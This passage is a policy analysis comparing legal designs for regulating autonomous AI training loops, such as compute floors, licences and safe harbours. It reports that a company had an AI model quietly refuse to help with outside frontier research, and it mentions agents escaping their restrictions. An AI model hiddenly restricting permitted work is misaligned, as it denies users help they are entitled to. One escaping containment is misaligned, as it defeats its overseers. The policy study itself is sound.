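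In June 2026, Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, suggested an even narrower restriction (reproduced in Willison 2026). The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard was criticising Anthropic for doing nearly the opposite. Anthropic used its best model for its own research, but had limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help outsiders with work such as building systems to train large models. Users would not have been able to see these limits, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Willison, Anthropic retreated after an outcry from researchers.

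Howard argued that this arrangement would "by definition" stop the frontier from advancing and would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. The second argument is stronger, because rivals could use the leader's model to catch up. But a rival could also use that model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The restriction would then apply to the rival, and the old leader could use the rival's model in the same way. The arrangement might therefore slow each leader while the frontier kept advancing.

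If a legislature turned this proposal into law, a regulator would have to decide which model ranked first, and a company could avoid first place by keeping its best model out of the rankings. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement at all and would rather open it to as many people as possible. The proposal was a challenge to companies that say they want a slowdown. It would leave version C legal and might give the researcher a better model for running it.

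### A ban on everyone above a floor

The invented clause already has a floor, set at 10²² operations in any 30 days in the earlier example. Version C stays legal for about 116 rounds in that period. Beyond that, a prosecutor would have to prove the amount of computing as well as the missing approvals. Cluster logs usually record hours, not operations, and the number of operations per hour depends on how close the chips run to their peak speed. On 32 H100 chips, the loop would cross the floor in nine days at 40% of peak speed, but would take 18 days at 20%. A floor of 7,000 H100-hours would be about as strict at 40% and much easier to prove, although a regulator would need to publish conversion rates for other chips.

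The floor could instead depend on capability. A federal testing body could list the models that do well on AI research tasks, and the ban would apply only to loops that start from a listed model or a descendant of one. The prosecutor would have to prove which model the researcher used, often with a provenance test. Version C would be illegal at any scale if the Chinese model were on the list, and legal otherwise. But a loop that started from an unlisted model could produce a model capable enough to be listed, without anyone having tested it.

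A legislature that used both floors would have to decide whether the ban requires meeting both or just one. If the ban required both a listed model and a large amount of computing, a university could run small loops on the strongest open-weight model available. If either were enough, the ban would cover those loops as well as large loops on weak models.

The usual objection to a floor is that people will work just below it. Several French labour rules apply once a firm has 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many French firms with 49. A researcher could use 9.9 × 10²¹ operations every month and complete nearly 1,400 rounds in a year without breaking the law. Several groups could pass the same model around and finish sooner. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that there are many ways to count training compute, so companies could choose methods that keep them below a threshold. Regulators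 might respond with burdensome audits that don't improve safety.

Supporters of a floor can answer that they want people to run smaller loops. If 10²² operations is safe, many researchers can stop just short of it without doing harm. This answer works for separate projects, but not for a series that keeps improving the same model. The law could cover a series by counting all computing since the last human approval, even when another group takes over the model. The researcher's year of work would then need 11 reviews. American banking law similarly requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and makes it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report.

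As with any compute threshold, a regulator would need to know what small autonomous training loops could achieve and have the power to lower the floor as algorithms improve.

### Developer duties, plus a notice or licence for anyone running a loop

The law could keep the existing kinds of duty for large developers and require anyone else who runs a loop to notify an agency or get a licence. The notice might state who is responsible, the starting model, the loop's goal, its computing limit and how to shut it down. Version C would be legal once the researcher had sent the notice. To prove a breach, the agency would have to show that the researcher ran a loop with no notice on file. It would not have to prove how capable the model was.

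Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, has worked out the developer-based half in detail. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law for any developer that has both trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending condition would cover start-ups that have raised a lot of money but earned little, which the state laws largely exempt from their heaviest duties.

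The proposal also requires more than the state laws do. The government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and every framework would have to address five risks, including automated AI research. Companies would report confidentially to the government every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. The reports would include the share of computing used for autonomous work and the share of that work's results that people examine.

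ARI also proposes a test of whether human oversight is meaningful. It covers whether people can and do intervene before results feed into further research, and whether the volume and speed of the work leave time to assess each action. The supervisor must have enough information, and the review procedures must keep people in control. A manager who approved 144 rounds a day would probably fail this test. Failing would not be an offence in itself, because the test determines what the company has to report and the blueprint does not ban the loop.

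In an emergency, senior officials could issue a 72-hour order halting a company's development work or its internal use of a model. The order would then lapse unless the government had asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The blueprint would place no duties on the researcher in version C. ARI concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to eventually define frontier models by their capabilities, but the $100 million condition would still exclude the university. A company's compliance with federal law would replace a state requirement only where the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective, so a state could add a notice requirement for everyone the blueprint doesn't cover.

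Representative Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would also combine rules for large developers with a licensing agency, but the plan as reported does not include a quick licence for universities.

The main objection to a rule without a floor is that it would burden thousands of harmless researchers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the cautionary example of HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs and services. Read literally, it might have covered a company that advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A notice requirement with the broad wording tested earlier would similarly cover students who used software to find a good learning rate.

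The burden depends on whether the rules require a licence or only a notice. Suppose 5,000 research groups a year want to run a loop. If each licence application takes an official one day, the agency needs about 23 full-time officials, and a student with a three-month project may run out of time while waiting. A notice could be an online form that takes 15 minutes to fill in and that an official reviews only if something looks unusual.

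EU rules on genetically modified microorganisms combine notices and licences. A laboratory notifies the authorities before it first uses its premises for the safest class of work, and can then start other projects in that class without another notice. It needs prior consent for the two most dangerous classes. A law on training loops could likewise require one notice per cluster for small loops and a licence for large loops or those that start from the strongest models.

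A notice does not make a loop safe, and some people would not send one, so the agency would also need the power to stop a loop that worried it. ARI's 72-hour order is a good model because it is fast and a court reviews it quickly, but a legislature would have to extend it beyond large developers.

### A general ban with a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which otherwise forbidden conduct is legal. A general ban on the loop might exempt research that uses fewer than 10²² operations, runs on computers with no internet connection, keeps the resulting models on those computers and produces a complete log. Version C could be small enough, but the researcher would also have to disconnect the cluster and keep the log. Publishing the weights, as in version D, would end the protection.

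The safe harbour differs from a floor in who bears the burden of proof. A floor is part of the offence, so the prosecutor has to prove that the loop exceeded it. American legislatures can usually make an exemption like the safe harbour a defence that the accused has to prove. The prosecutor would then need to prove only that the researcher ran a loop. This would make it easier to convict someone who had kept no records, but a court might also convict a careful researcher who had lost them. A fairer version would require the researcher to produce some evidence of containment and leave the prosecutor to disprove it.

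Containment is the weak point, because even OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had escaped their restrictions, and a university would have fewer people watching. Physically disconnecting the cluster from the internet is more reliable than restricting an agent with software, and easier for an inspector to check. But the agent then couldn't look up papers or download new data, so some useful experiments would not qualify.

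Officials would also learn nothing about research inside the safe harbour unless somebody published it. They might not realise that small loops were becoming more effective, which they would need to know to set the size limit. Requiring a notice as a condition of the exemption would largely solve this.

| Design | Version C | What the enforcer must prove | Main gap | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
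| Ban for large developers only | Legal | The company's size; a loop without approvals | Start-ups, universities and individuals | Howard's, for one laboratory |
| Ban on everyone above a floor | Legal up to the floor | A loop without approvals; the computing used or the model's listing | Efficient loops below the floor | None of the three |
| Developer duties plus notice or licence | Legal after notice or with a licence | For a company, a breached duty; for others, a loop with no notice or licence | People who do not notify | ARI's for the developer duties; Khanna's for licensing |
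| General ban with a safe harbour | Legal if small, disconnected and logged | A loop; possibly that the exemption does not apply | Failed containment | None of the three |

### Stricter rules for larger users

An activity-based rule can be stricter for some firms than for others. Borio and colleagues point out that a rule meant to protect the whole financial system should be stricter for firms with a larger share of an activity. For instance, all payment companies might have to meet operational standards, with tougher ones for a company that handles much of a country's payments. This puts large firms at a disadvantage, which Borio and colleagues regard as a consequence of the greater risk those firms create.

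A rule on loops could work the same way. Developers of every size might need one human approval for every 10²² operations, and a company with a large share of the country's AI chips might also need an outside auditor to confirm that its approvals were genuine. Because a university or small company would need the same approvals, a large company could not escape the requirement by handing the work to a smaller one.

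Borio and colleagues also suggest that large technology companies may have to put their financial business in a separate subsidiary, so that regulators can supervise it without applying financial rules to the rest of the company. Regulators could similarly require an AI company to run automated training only on designated clusters. Inspectors would check the approvals there, and any training that an agent started on the company's other computers, even a single round, would be a breach.
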